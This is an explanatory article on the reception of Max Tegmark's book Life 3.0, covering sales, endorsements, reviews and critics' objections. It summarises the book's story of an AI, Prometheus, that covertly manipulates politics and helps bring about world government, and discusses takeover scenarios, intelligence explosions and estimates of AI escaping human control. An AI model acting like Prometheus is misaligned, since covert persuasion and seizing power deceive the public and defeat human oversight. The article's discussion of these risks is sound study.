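# The reception and influence of Max Tegmark's Life 3.0

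## What is Life 3.0, and how widely was it bought and recommended?

*Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is a popular science book by Max Tegmark, a Swedish-American physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It is about what happens if machines surpass human intelligence, and what people might do beforehand to steer the outcome. Tegmark became known for his work in cosmology, and his earlier popular book *Our Mathematical Universe* was about the ultimate nature of reality. By 2017 he was also an established AI campaigner. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit focused on the risks of powerful technology, which he leads. Knopf published *Life 3.0* in the United States on 29 August 2017, at $28 for 364 pages, and sent Tegmark on a tour of five American cities, according to the press notice in Knopf Doubleday's *Media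 Center*. Allen Lane published it in Britain.

### The book's argument

The title comes from Tegmark's way of classifying life by how far it can redesign itself. In Scientific American's *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, an excerpt from the book, he defines life very broadly, as a process that can keep its complexity and replicate. He calls a creature's body its hardware, and its skills and knowledge its software. In Life 1.0, evolution sets both. A bacterium swims towards sugar because its DNA contains the rule for doing so, and it never learns new rules. Human beings are Life 2.0. Their bodies evolved, but they learn most of what they know. Tegmark argues that they must, because the connections in an adult brain store about 100 terabytes, while human DNA holds about one gigabyte. Life 3.0, which does not yet exist, would redesign its hardware as well. Tegmark admits that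 the borders are fuzzy. Mice might count as 1.1, and people with pacemakers and artificial knees as 2.1.

Tegmark expects that if anything brings about the third stage, it will be AI. The key step is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do intellectual tasks across the board at least as well as people. Such a machine could also do AI research, so it might design a better successor, which would then design an even better one. This process, called recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion, could lead to superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level. The argument relies on a claim about physics that Tegmark calls substrate independence, which is that a computation, and so perhaps a mind, does not depend on the material that carries it out.

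The book opens with a short story in which the Omega Team, a group inside a technology company, secretly builds an AI named Prometheus. The AI makes the team rich, helps it sway politics and finally brings about a world government. Later, Tegmark describes twelve possible futures, with or without superintelligence. In one, a benevolent AI dictator keeps everyone safe but limits their freedom. In another, people hold a godlike AI captive and live off its inventions. In others, machines wipe out humanity, keep a few people as if in a zoo, or replace humanity as its accepted descendants. One future is a surveillance state that nobody can topple, and another is a return to farming without advanced technology. Tegmark endorses none of the twelve and invites readers to say which they would want.

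Tegmark argues that the danger comes from AI's competence rather than from malice. A very capable system pursues whatever goals it has, and if those goals differ from people's, people may lose out, much as ants do when engineers who bear them no ill will flood a valley for a dam. He therefore emphasizes value alignment, which means making an AI system's goals agree with those of people, and more broadly AI safety, the research that aims to keep AI systems reliable, controllable and beneficial. He thinks the stakes include existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

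### Two weeks on the list

The book entered the *New York Times* hardcover nonfiction list of 17 September 2017 at no. 11, according to LibraryAware's *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2017), a reprint for library users. That list reflects sales for the week ending Saturday 2 September. The book was published on the Tuesday of that week, so it was on sale for only five days of it. LibraryAware ranks it at no. 15, the last place, on the list of 24 September, which reflects sales to 9 September. The Bestseller Observatory's *LIFE 3.0*, an entry in an archive of the newspaper's lists, gives it two weeks in all on the hardcover list. The book also made the newspaper's monthly list of business books in September and October, and a catalogue tag at Book Filter Hub dates the September list to the 10th.

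Neil deGrasse Tyson's *Astrophysics for People in a Hurry* was no. 1 on the same list in both weeks. Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*, by then an old book, rose from no. 14 to no. 12 while *Life 3.0* fell from no. 11 to no. 15. Independent shops seem to have sold rather fewer copies of Tegmark's book than the rest of the trade. The American Booksellers Association (2017) ranked it no. 34 in the first week of September. But that list also includes cookbooks and *Guinness World Records*, which push other books down, so the gap between 11 and 34 overstates the difference.

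"New York Times bestseller" is therefore an accurate label, and the MIT Press Bookstore's entry for *Life 3.0* still led with it in June 2026. The label means only that the book ranked on the list in at least one week, by the newspaper's own reckoning, and doesn't show how many copies were sold. According to *Here's how the NYT crafts bestseller lists*, a radio report for NPR (Horowitz-Ghazi, 2026), the newspaper surveys tens of thousands of bookshops every week and keeps their names secret. Patrick Healy, the editor who oversees standards there, told Horowitz-Ghazi that the data cover the majority of book sales in the country. Authors have always tried to game the list, in recent decades mostly through bulk purchases, and since 1995 the newspaper has printed a dagger beside titles where it detects them. LibraryAware's reprints of the list show no dagger beside *Life 3.0*, but they show none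 beside any book, so they may omit the mark. Nothing suggests that anyone bought Tegmark's book in bulk.

The number of copies a book must sell to make the New York Times bestseller list depends on the season. A study by the network scientist Albert-László Barabási and colleagues, which Northeastern University's *Scientists decode what makes a New York Times bestseller* summarises, put the figure at more than 10,000 in late December, when people buy books as gifts. September is quieter. In the week to 24 September 2017, the hardcover nonfiction title in 25th place on the Publishers Weekly (2017) list sold 4,133 copies. That list uses different data, is from two weeks later and gives no figure for *Life 3.0*, but a few thousand copies a week is a reasonable guess for the book's best weeks.

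Even a brief appearance on the bestseller list is unusual for a science book. *Write a best-seller with help from big data* (Dosu, 2018) reports that Barabási and Burcu Yucesoy looked at a decade of hardcovers on the *New York Times* lists, 2,025 of them nonfiction, and found that science books made up only 1.1 percent of bestsellers. Only a handful of authors hold a place for more than a few weeks. Barabási also found that nearly all bestsellers build their sales from the first week. *Life 3.0* fits that pattern, with a strong launch supported by a publisher's tour and famous names, then a quick slide off the chart. It may well have kept selling steadily for years below the threshold, but the lists would not show those sales.

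No reliable total of copies sold is public, for the United States or the world, so precise sales figures given without a source can't be checked. Penguin, the British publisher, calls the paperback "the international bestseller" in its *Life 3.0* entry but gives no supporting figure. Foreign editions exist, including a 576-page Greek hardcover, but the number of languages would be a poor guide to sales in any of them.

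### What readers' ratings add

The best public number for the book's audience comes from Goodreads, a website where readers log and rate what they read. In March 2026, *Life 3.0* had 27,609 ratings there, averaging almost exactly 4.0 out of 5. Nearly three-quarters of the raters gave it four or five stars, and about 6 percent gave it one or two. Goodreads also counted 70,862 people who had marked the book as one they wanted to read, but that figure doesn't show how many of them went on to read it.

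The Goodreads rating count is a rough minimum for the book's reach, because each rating comes from an account claiming some acquaintance with the book, and most readers of any book never rate it. Goodreads pools ratings across editions, and the total had been growing for more than eight years, so it also reflects slow sales that a weekly chart misses. It does not measure the number of buyers, because people can also rate borrowed copies. The average rating is less informative, because people who choose to read a book about superintelligence are already interested in the subject, and only some of them choose to rate it.

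The written reviews are more divided than the average rating suggests. Of the first ten on Goodreads, four are plainly hostile, and the split seems to depend on what the reader already knew. Two of the milder reviewers call themselves newcomers to the subject, and one of them, writing in Romanian, guesses that the book would bore anyone who knows the field. The harshest reviewers tend to have read other books on AI and found little new in Tegmark's. Some had read *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made a drier, more technical case for worrying about AI. Ten reviews out of some 2,500 are a tiny, non-random sample, but the pattern fits Tegmark's aim of bringing outsiders into a discussion that specialists were already having.

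### Musk's tweet and Musk's money

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter the day it came out, calling it "worth reading" and adding that AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. CNBC, Brown (*Elon Musk Says Humans Need to Read This Book*) and International Business Times (*Elon Musk warns AI will be 'best or worst thing for humanity'*) reported the tweet the same day. Musk had also called the book "a compelling guide" in a blurb for its jacket.

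Musk had used the same words as in the tweet, "worth reading", for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in August 2014, when he warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons (International Business Times, *Elon Musk*, August 2014). He had therefore held this view for at least three years and had already funded work on the problem, so Tegmark's book did not change his mind. In January 2015, after an FLI conference in Puerto Rico, he gave the institute $10 million, as Galef (2015) announced on FLI's behalf in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*. The money was for research grants, open to applicants anywhere in the world. Most of it was to go to technical work on AI and the rest to fields such as law, economics and ethics, according to CSER (2015), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, where Musk was an adviser.

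Musk was by far the best-known donor to the organisation Tegmark led, though it matters a little that his money funded a grant programme and not Tegmark's own living. His recommendation is good evidence of how the book got noticed, but this connection makes it much weaker as an outside judgement of the book's quality. Newspaper readers in August 2017 would often not have known about the connection.

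### Hawking's sentence

The physicist Stephen Hawking's endorsement on the jacket, which Penguin Random House prints in full, says that Tegmark's book will help the reader join "the most important conversation of our time." The phrase comes from the title of the book's first chapter, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil also used it in his endorsement. The Future of Life Institute's podcast *Life 3.0* (2017) led with Musk, Hawking and Kurzweil when it introduced Tegmark on publication day.

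Hawking's endorsement opens by urging everyone, "not only scientists, industrialists and generals", to ask what they can do now to gain the benefits of AI and avoid the risks. Apart from the words "of future AI", the same sentence had already appeared at the end of an article that Hawking, Tegmark, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek published in the *Huffington Post* in April 2014. The blogger Wei quoted the passage at the time in *We should take Skynet seriously*. The Independent, a British newspaper, soon ran a slightly different version of the article, *Stephen Hawking*, with only Hawking's name in the headline.

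The four scientists were writing in response to *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a superhuman machine. They argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that machines might then repeatedly improve their own design. They wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can control it. They complained that hardly anyone studied the problem outside a few nonprofit institutes, and named four, including FLI, which Tegmark had just helped to found. Their few paragraphs already contain much of the argument of *Life 3.0*.

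Häggström (2014), a Swedish mathematician, pointed out that the article closely resembled an earlier text of Tegmark's in both content and style, and guessed that Tegmark had started the project and written the text. If this well-informed guess is right, Tegmark himself wrote one of the two sentences attributed to Hawking on the jacket of *Life 3.0*. Hawking had put his name to the article in 2014 and presumably still agreed with it, so the quotation was not deceptive, but readers who thought both sentences were written about the book would have been wrong about that one.

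### The other names on the jacket

Several of the remaining endorsers had institutional ties to Tegmark. Hawking and Russell sat with Tegmark on the advisory board of the Cambridge centre (Moss, 2014). The centre's co-founders included the astronomer Martin Rees, who found the book riveting, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn had also co-founded FLI, and his jacket quotation praises Tegmark's "unique vantage point" as its leader. Bostrom provided a quotation too. In July 2015, FLI had awarded a joint grant of £1 million to the Cambridge centre and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, with money from Musk and the funder Open Philanthropy (Oxford University, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, 2015).

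Publishers routinely collect jacket quotations from an author's friends and colleagues, and in 2017 the people best placed to judge a book on superintelligence were mostly people who already worried about it. These ties are not improper, but they mean that a dozen admiring quotations represent far fewer than a dozen independent opinions. The newspapers were more independent, and the *Telegraph* and the *Times* both chose *Life 3.0* as a book of the year, which Penguin advertises in its cover copy.

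### Obama and Gates

Former president Barack Obama recommended *Life 3.0* more than a year after its publication in 2017. He posted his annual lists on Facebook on 28 December 2018. The post, as reproduced by For Reading Addicts, names eighteen books he had already recommended that year, then alphabetically lists eleven more, including *Life 3.0*, under the heading "my other favorite books of 2018".

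Obama gave no reason for choosing *Life 3.0*. His post describes all the books, films and songs together as the ones he had found most thought-provoking or inspiring, or had "just plain loved", as *Barack Obama shares his favorite books, music and movies of 2018* (Hubbard and Simmons, 2018) also reports. The only book he commented on individually was Michelle Obama's memoir. The listing therefore shows that a former president read *Life 3.0* and liked it, but not whether he accepted its argument about superintelligence. It matters mainly because Obama had no evident connection with FLI, and his list, which was mostly novels, biography and politics, put the book before people who would never have looked for one about AI.

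In 2019 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, chose ten books on technology for *MIT Technology Review*. The World Economic Forum's *Bill Gates' top 10 breakthrough technologies of 2019* (2019) mentions *Life 3.0* among them, along with Harari's *Homo Deus*. In a comment reproduced in the blogger hselfe's *10 of Bill Gates's Favourite Books about Tech*, Gates recommends *Life 3.0* to anyone who wants to discuss how AI is shaping the world, and credits Tegmark with a scientific approach.

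## What did newspapers and science journals praise?

*Science* and *Nature*, the two best-known general science journals, both published reviews of *Life 3.0* by computer scientists in August 2017. *Science* put its review, by Haym Hirsh of Cornell University, online almost four weeks before the book went on sale. In the extract that Penguin Random House prints, Hirsh calls the book "original, accessible, and provocative" and places it between two earlier ones. *The Second Machine Age*, by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, covered the near-term economic effects of recent AI, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave a "more detailed analysis" of how AI might reach the human level and pass it. This comparison qualifies the praise, since it refers readers who want the full argument about superintelligence to Bostrom. Hirsh also applied to the book a line from Emerson that Tegmark quotes, about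 life being a journey and not a destination. He seems to have enjoyed the book's exploration of its subject more than any conclusion it reached.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, reviewed the book for *Nature* on 31 August. He wrote that he was "unlikely to disagree strongly" with its premise, that decisions people make now may settle whether life spreads through the universe and flourishes for billions of years. Russell had made much the same argument in his 2014 article with Tegmark, so his agreement adds little, and his more specific judgements are more useful. He found Tegmark's treatment of jobs compelling. He called the book "far from the last word on AI and the future", but granted that it offered a glimpse of "the hard thinking required". Two years later, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell complained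 that such thinking was still not happening, as far as he knew, and that many AI researchers had resorted to denial.

### Poole and the asteroid

Steven Poole, a British critic, reviewed the book for the *Telegraph* two days before its American publication. He ranked it with *Superintelligence* and above Harari's *Homo Deus*. He admired Tegmark's explanations of ideas from computing to cosmology, his careful definitions and the "intellectual modesty and subtlety" of his writing, and he found the book funny. Poole also wrote the newspaper's round-up of the year's best science books that November, so the *Telegraph*'s review and its later honour seem to reflect one critic's opinion.

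Poole doubted that philosophers would ever agree on the values that value alignment requires, or that anyone could predict what a mind far greater than a human one would do. He still thought the risk deserved attention, and compared it to an asteroid strike, which is unlikely but would be disastrous. Poole (2019), in *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?*, repeated the comparison and still highly recommended *Life 3.0*. In the same article he described the state of the art in AI as little more than playing chess and reading some medical scans. That description is long out of date, but it shows that Poole's concern did not depend on what machines could do at the time.

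The asteroid comparison is an argument from expected loss. Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L. A precaution costs C and would remove a share r of the risk. The precaution is worth taking if

p × r × L > C

so even a very improbable event can justify some effort if the loss is large enough. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs has hit the Earth once in about 66 million years. Taking that as the rate gives a chance of roughly 1 in 660,000 per century. If such an impact killed all eight billion people now alive, the expected toll would be about 12,000 deaths a century, or 120 a year. That would justify some telescopes to look for asteroids, though hardly a reorganisation of the world economy. People who also count the generations that would never be born get a much larger L, and a much stronger case.

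The test's weak point is that it sets no lower limit on p, so any probability above zero is enough if the claimed loss is big enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger threatens some vast harm unless you hand over your wallet, then threatens a vaster one when you don't believe the threat. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how to assess catastrophic risks in public debate, considers the objection that such reasoning would forbid almost anything. It replies that the objection is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny".

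That reply is right about the numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. Five percent is about 33,000 times the asteroid figure for a century. Even if the researchers' estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk from AI would still be well above that from an asteroid.

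But the asteroid rate rests on a physical record, while the AI figures are opinions and depend heavily on who is asked. The audience at the Harvard event in the same paper answered a slightly different version of the question before the discussion began and gave a mean of 50.5 percent. These people had chosen to attend an event on the subject, which probably explains much of the gap. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that human estimates still diverge widely. The paper also put the question to 241 language models, but they learned from human writing, so they can't provide an independent check on human opinion.

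Poor evidence does not make a very low estimate safe, however. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a tiny risk is really giving the risk on the assumption that the calculation is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Someone might argue that the danger from AI is one in a billion. But if there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1 percent if it is, then the possibility of a flaw alone adds a risk of one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the original estimate. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the risk with great confidence, though somebody still has to judge whether the 1 percent is right.

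Russell and Tegmark have also used asteroids, but their versions avoid small probabilities. In his 2019 article, Russell imagines that astronomers have found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, and asks whether anyone would wait until 2068 to start work. The collision is certain, but nobody knows how long the preparations will take. Russell is answering people who say that superintelligence is too far off to worry about. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), Tegmark imagines that half of all astronomers give an asteroid at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction, to match a 2022 survey of AI researchers. That is twice the median in the 2023 survey, though such surveys ask the question in several ways. Poole's argument about unlikely disasters is unnecessary at these odds, since few people would ignore even a 5 percent chance of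 extinction.

Poole's second doubt weakens his comparison more than Pascal's mugger does. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path years ahead, and so work out how hard to push it. If nobody can predict a far greater mind, it is hard to estimate p for AI, and just as hard to estimate r, the share of the risk that research done now would remove. The comparison is therefore a good argument against ignoring an unlikely catastrophe, but it gives little help in deciding how much to spend, or on what.

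### Falk and Keating on a physicist's AI book

The science journalist Dan Falk called *Life 3.0* "significantly more grounded" than Tegmark's previous book, *Our Mathematical Universe*, in his Undark review, *In 'Life 3.0,' Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia* (2017). Several reviewers had found the earlier book too speculative, with its multiple universes and its Platonism. Falk spent much of the review on the nearer-term topics in *Life 3.0*, above all "robojudges", AI systems that might decide court cases quickly and without the prejudices of human judges. He was pleased that Tegmark recognized that such systems may absorb prejudice from their training data and may not give defendants an intelligible reason for the verdict.

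Falk also thought the survey of theories of consciousness "remarkably thorough", though he noted that some thinkers would object to treating the brain as a computer. His main reservation was that readers of *Superintelligence*, or of Brynjolfsson and McAfee's earlier *Race Against the Machine*, would find some of the material familiar, but he still found plenty that was new. The hostile readers on Goodreads who knew the field had the same complaint but gave it far more weight.

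Brian Keating (2018), a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, reviewed the book for *Physics Today* in *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*. He found that Tegmark made a "persuasive case" that AI could ruin civilisation unless people act with extreme care. He liked the well-reasoned argument, the personal anecdotes and the opening story, which reminded him of a screenplay, but he objected to the definition of life. On his reading, Tegmark defines life narrowly, as information processing that keeps its complexity after replication, so a bacterium might not obviously count as alive but a thermostat should.

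The thermostat objection fails because Tegmark's definition requires a living thing to replicate, and a thermostat doesn't copy itself. His first example in the book, which LibraryAware reprints in part, is a bacterium copying its DNA. Keating's complaint about the numbering is fairer but minor. He thought the decimals were unnecessary and asked what could separate Life 3.1 from Life 3.1415. Tegmark uses the decimals only loosely, and his argument doesn't depend on measuring them.

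Keating's criticism of the book's treatment of Musk and FLI was stronger. He complained of "too much hagiography of Musk", too many plugs for funding the institute, and too many photographs and lists of people at dinners after workshops. He counted this among "a few minor irritations", but Musk's ties to the institute and the book make it more than a matter of taste. Keating gave too little room to two other questions. Tegmark describes fatal accidents with machines, including the death of a Ford worker struck by a robotic arm in 1979, but suggests that future AI would be immune to software bugs. Keating was not convinced, and he also asked what would happen if two AIs fought over scarce resources.

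Keating, writing in Physics Today, thought Tegmark was more hopeful than Hawking or Musk about living with superhuman AI. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, the magazine's later review of Russell's *Human Compatible*, described *Life 3.0* as mostly about ways a superintelligence "might be horrible to us". Tegmark's twelve futures support both impressions, since some are comfortable and others involve extinction.

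### Who the book was for

*The Times* of London gave the book its warmest newspaper review, calling it "rich and visionary" and saying that everyone should read it. The reviewer also credited Tegmark with building "a remarkable consensus" that AI researchers should work on keeping superintelligent machines under control. The extract on Penguin Random House's page has several cuts, and publishers choose such passages to sell books, so it may omit any reservations the reviewer had.

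The Christian Science Monitor's *3 science books compelling enough to speak to all readers* recommended *Life 3.0* in August 2017 alongside books by Bob Berman and Richard Dawkins. The reviewer found Tegmark fascinating and predicted that much of the book would "quietly terrify" its readers, probably against his intention. The notice describes Life 3.0 as software that designs more software, which leaves out the hardware.

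Librarians were less sure that the book would suit everybody. Natalie Browning, a college librarian in Virginia, wrote in *Library Journal* that it was a "must-read" for people already immersed in technology but "not for the casual reader". John Beidler of the University of Scranton, writing in the academic library magazine *Choice*, recommended it to graduate students, faculty and professionals, and singled out the summaries that end each chapter. LibraryAware reprints both reviews. The popular science writer Brian Clegg found Tegmark's style approachable, but gave the book three stars and thought it would have worked better at half the length. Clegg is usually nervous about fiction in science books, but he liked the Omega Team story. The long list of future scenarios bored him. Tegmark's prose seems to have been easy to read, but the number of subjects he covered made the book difficult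 for newcomers.

### Agreement across professions

Most reviewers praised Tegmark's explanations, and several admired the book's range. Far fewer said he had changed their minds about the danger. Keating came closest when he called the case persuasive, and Russell had accepted that case years before. Hirsh, Poole, Falk and Clegg all compared the book with *Superintelligence*. Only Poole rated the two equally, while Clegg thought readers probably needed both.

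The journalists were generally the most enthusiastic, and Keating, the one physicist, broadly approved but quibbled about definitions. The widest disagreement was between two computer scientists. Russell had praised the book's treatment of jobs, but a later reviewer in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a professional society for computing, thought Tegmark mentioned the threat to jobs only in passing. This reviewer also thought *Life 3.0* was "hardly about AI at all", apart from one chapter, and clearly preferred books by two AI researchers, Toby Walsh and Melanie Mitchell. Russell regarded superintelligence as a problem to start work on at once, while the later reviewer regarded it as pure speculation. That difference probably explains their verdicts on the book better than their shared profession does.

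## What did critics object to, and do the objections hold?

Reviewers outside computer science also thought *Life 3.0* was too speculative. Kirkus Reviews called it "expert but often wildly speculative". Its reviewer admired the chapter on consciousness but thought many of the scenarios read like science fiction. Frank Rose (2017) was more specific in *When Machines Run Amok*, his *Wall Street Journal* review, which appeared on the book's publication day. He thought Tegmark made the whole exercise "seem divorced from reality" by neither refuting nor championing most of his possible futures.

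### Futures without probabilities

Rose also gave Tegmark's answer, which is that readers should decide what they want to happen instead of being told what will. He found this noble, "if a tad naive". It is a sensible place to start, because nobody can plan for a future without some view of whether it would be good. But knowing what you want doesn't tell you what to do. The usual way to compare policies is

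value of a policy = sum over all futures of (probability of the future under that policy × how good it would be)

Tegmark asks readers to score possible futures, but not to estimate how likely each attempt is to succeed, which can change the option they should support. Suppose a reader scores a utopia shared with machines at 10, a world that bans superintelligence at 6 and extinction at 0. If aiming for the utopia succeeds 30% of the time, a ban holds 90% of the time, and failure in either case means extinction, then aiming for the utopia has an expected score of 3 and the ban has one of 5.4. This reader should support the ban despite preferring the utopia.

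Any exact probability would have been a guess in 2017, so Tegmark was honest not to give one. But that doesn't fully answer Rose's objection. The book didn't need precise probabilities, and it could have said more about roughly which decisions make which futures more likely.

Tegmark later asked AI companies for the kind of estimate that his book had left out. In May 2025, he and three of his students at MIT proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, according to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a *Guardian* article copied on News Sniffer. The name refers to the physicist Arthur Compton, who approved the first atomic bomb test after putting the odds of a runaway fusion reaction at slightly less than one in three million. PC Gamer reported that Tegmark's own calculations gave a 90 percent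 chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity. Like other estimates of AI risk, that figure deserves much less trust than Compton's, which rested on known physics.

### A takeover in days

In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson attacked the book's speculation about "foom", slang for an intelligence explosion that is over in days. He argued that foom was the book's real subject, although Tegmark says the book is about life that redesigns its hardware. In the book's Omega Team story, an AI called Prometheus rewrites its own software four times in five hours. Five hours later, it can do half the jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, without vast hardware or large sets of examples to learn from, and no rival team comes close.

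Hanson looked in the book for arguments that one machine could suddenly take over, and found few. Tegmark suspects that there are simpler designs for a thinking machine than the one evolution produced, and notes that a balance between several superintelligences might not last. He also notes that a team with a fast enough method could stay ahead, but Hanson replied that this is little evidence about whether anyone will find such a method. Tegmark adds that human societies have coordinated over ever larger distances, but Hanson replied that a slow trend towards coordination hardly implies a sudden takeover by one machine. Hanson also pointed out that people mostly learn specific skills and transfer them badly, so Tegmark was imagining a machine that generalises far better than people do.

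The evidence of 2026 supports part of each man's view. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. According to Cotra's (2026) summary of the findings, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, capabilities there advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, and METR judged that AI automation was probably the large majority of the reason the faster pace had lasted. Outsiders can't properly check the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible readings.

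Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimated how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Capability depends on training compute and on better software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the total, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. (That range follows if software had supplied between half and two-thirds of the earlier growth.) Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3. Researchers also need compute for their experiments, and if labour and experiments matter equally, then

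speed-up in software = √(speed-up in labour)

so labour must go 4 to 9 times faster. Good ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, which brings the estimate to roughly 10. Staff at Anthropic informally report about 12.

Machines therefore already help to build better machines, and Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But on these figures a tenfold speed-up in labour only doubles the pace of progress, because the experiments still need hardware, a limit Prometheus did not face. Today's models also got their general ability from enormous quantities of data, and several companies are building them at once. Hanson's scepticism has held up well on those points, though it is less reassuring about how fast AI may advance from here.

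### Too much Milky Way?

Other critics accepted the speculation but wanted it to focus on different subjects. The historian Yuval Noah Harari reviewed the book for the *Guardian* on 22 September 2017, and Gulf News reprinted the review as *We are ignoring the AI apocalypse*. He thought Tegmark explained the basic terms well and was right to worry about competence instead of evil robots, but he wanted more about AI combined with biotechnology. Harari argued that with enough data about people's bodies and behaviour, "rather crude and dumb AI" could predict their feelings, choose for them and manipulate their desires. In this scenario, one version of which he called "apocalypse by shopping", elections and free markets would become obsolete because authority would pass to whatever knew people better than they knew themselves.

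The Omega Team story partly addresses Harari's objection. Prometheus takes power mainly by persuasion. Its owners set up news channels around the world, do honest investigative journalism, and run covert campaigns for free trade and for cuts in taxes, social services and military spending. But Prometheus is already superhuman, and Harari argued that much weaker machines would be enough. He was right about the order of events, at least in that chatbots able to hold a long personal conversation arrived well before superintelligence. The biological half of his argument has mattered less so far, because those chatbots learned to converse from text, without measurements of anyone's body.

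Harari also feared that most readers would not follow Tegmark in thinking on a cosmic scale, although he thought Tegmark was "probably correct" to do so. Political systems barely manage decisions that span decades, he wrote, and people busy with Donald Trump and Brexit had no time to think about an AI takeover. Harari was predicting how readers would react, and Tegmark's argument could be sound even if the prediction came true.

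Leonardo Impett, a scholar of computing and culture, was more critical of the cosmology. He complained in New Left Review 111 (2018) that the book has more detail about the Milky Way's structure than about how machine learning works, "never mind the role these systems play in global capitalism". A whole chapter covers such things as Dyson spheres, which would surround a star to collect its energy, and power plants that run on black holes.

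Impett's complaint is fair to that chapter but not to the whole book. Tegmark does explain how neural networks learn, and Derek Sivers copied part of the explanation into his published notes on the book. An earlier chapter covers courts, weapons and jobs. Rose came away from it with an image of bumblebee-sized drones that could kill chosen people by drilling into their heads. Tegmark also describes an open letter against autonomous weapons, which more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed. Hanson doubted that the letter's demand was practical. Governments have banned few military technologies, and he thought a ban would work only for a weapon that was both unusually harmful and unusually easy to police.

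Impett has a stronger case on capitalism, as the book's treatment of jobs shows. Tegmark calls a basic income, an unconditional monthly payment to everyone, the simplest solution to mass unemployment. Kirkus thought his solutions "a stretch", and Hanson pointed out that Tegmark doesn't specify which level of government would pay, or whether it could tax the assets that would still be valuable once AI did most of the work. If the profits went to a few companies in one or two countries, governments elsewhere might have little to tax. The remedy therefore depends on who owns the machines, the subject Impett thought the book neglected.

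A newer version of this criticism is about motives. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) argues that technology's "prophets" present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can protect humanity from it. Impett had already remarked on the wealthy industrialists in AI safety circles. These criticisms are a good reason to examine who gains from a warning, but a self-interested warning can still be correct.

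### Can a mind learn without a body?

Impett's most interesting objection concerns substrate independence. Tegmark builds up to that idea from a very simple electronic part, the NAND gate. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 0 only when both are 1. Other logical operations follow from it:

NOT a = a NAND a

a AND b = NOT (a NAND b)

a OR b = (NOT a) NAND (NOT b)

With enough of these gates, an engineer can reproduce any table that assigns an output to each combination of inputs. Tegmark then cites Alan Turing's result that a computer with a certain minimum set of abilities can simulate any other, given unlimited time and memory. Tegmark concludes that computation is substrate-independent. If intelligence is a matter of computation, as Tegmark says most AI researchers believe, then a machine could in principle be as intelligent as a person.

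Impett accepted Turing's ideas but objected to the further claim that intelligence "needs no body, only an internet connection". In his view "universality and disembodiment are unrelated", and many AI researchers doubted that a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter, without touching and interfering with the world.

As a point of logic this is right. Universality means that for any computable way f of turning inputs x into outputs, there is some program p that makes a universal computer U behave the same way:

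U(p, x) = f(x)

But the equation gives no method of finding p, and it doesn't settle what experience a learner would need to find it. If someone could copy a carpenter's brain into a computer, the program would have the carpenter's knowledge of how oak behaves under a chisel without ever having held one, but only because the carpenter had. Impett is a little unfair to Tegmark, however, who uses the phrase about the internet connection to explain how a machine with the wrong goals could do harm without a robot body, not to propose a theory of learning.

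Whether a machine can learn about the world mostly from text and images is a separate, empirical question, and there is now a lot of evidence on it. One common measure is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

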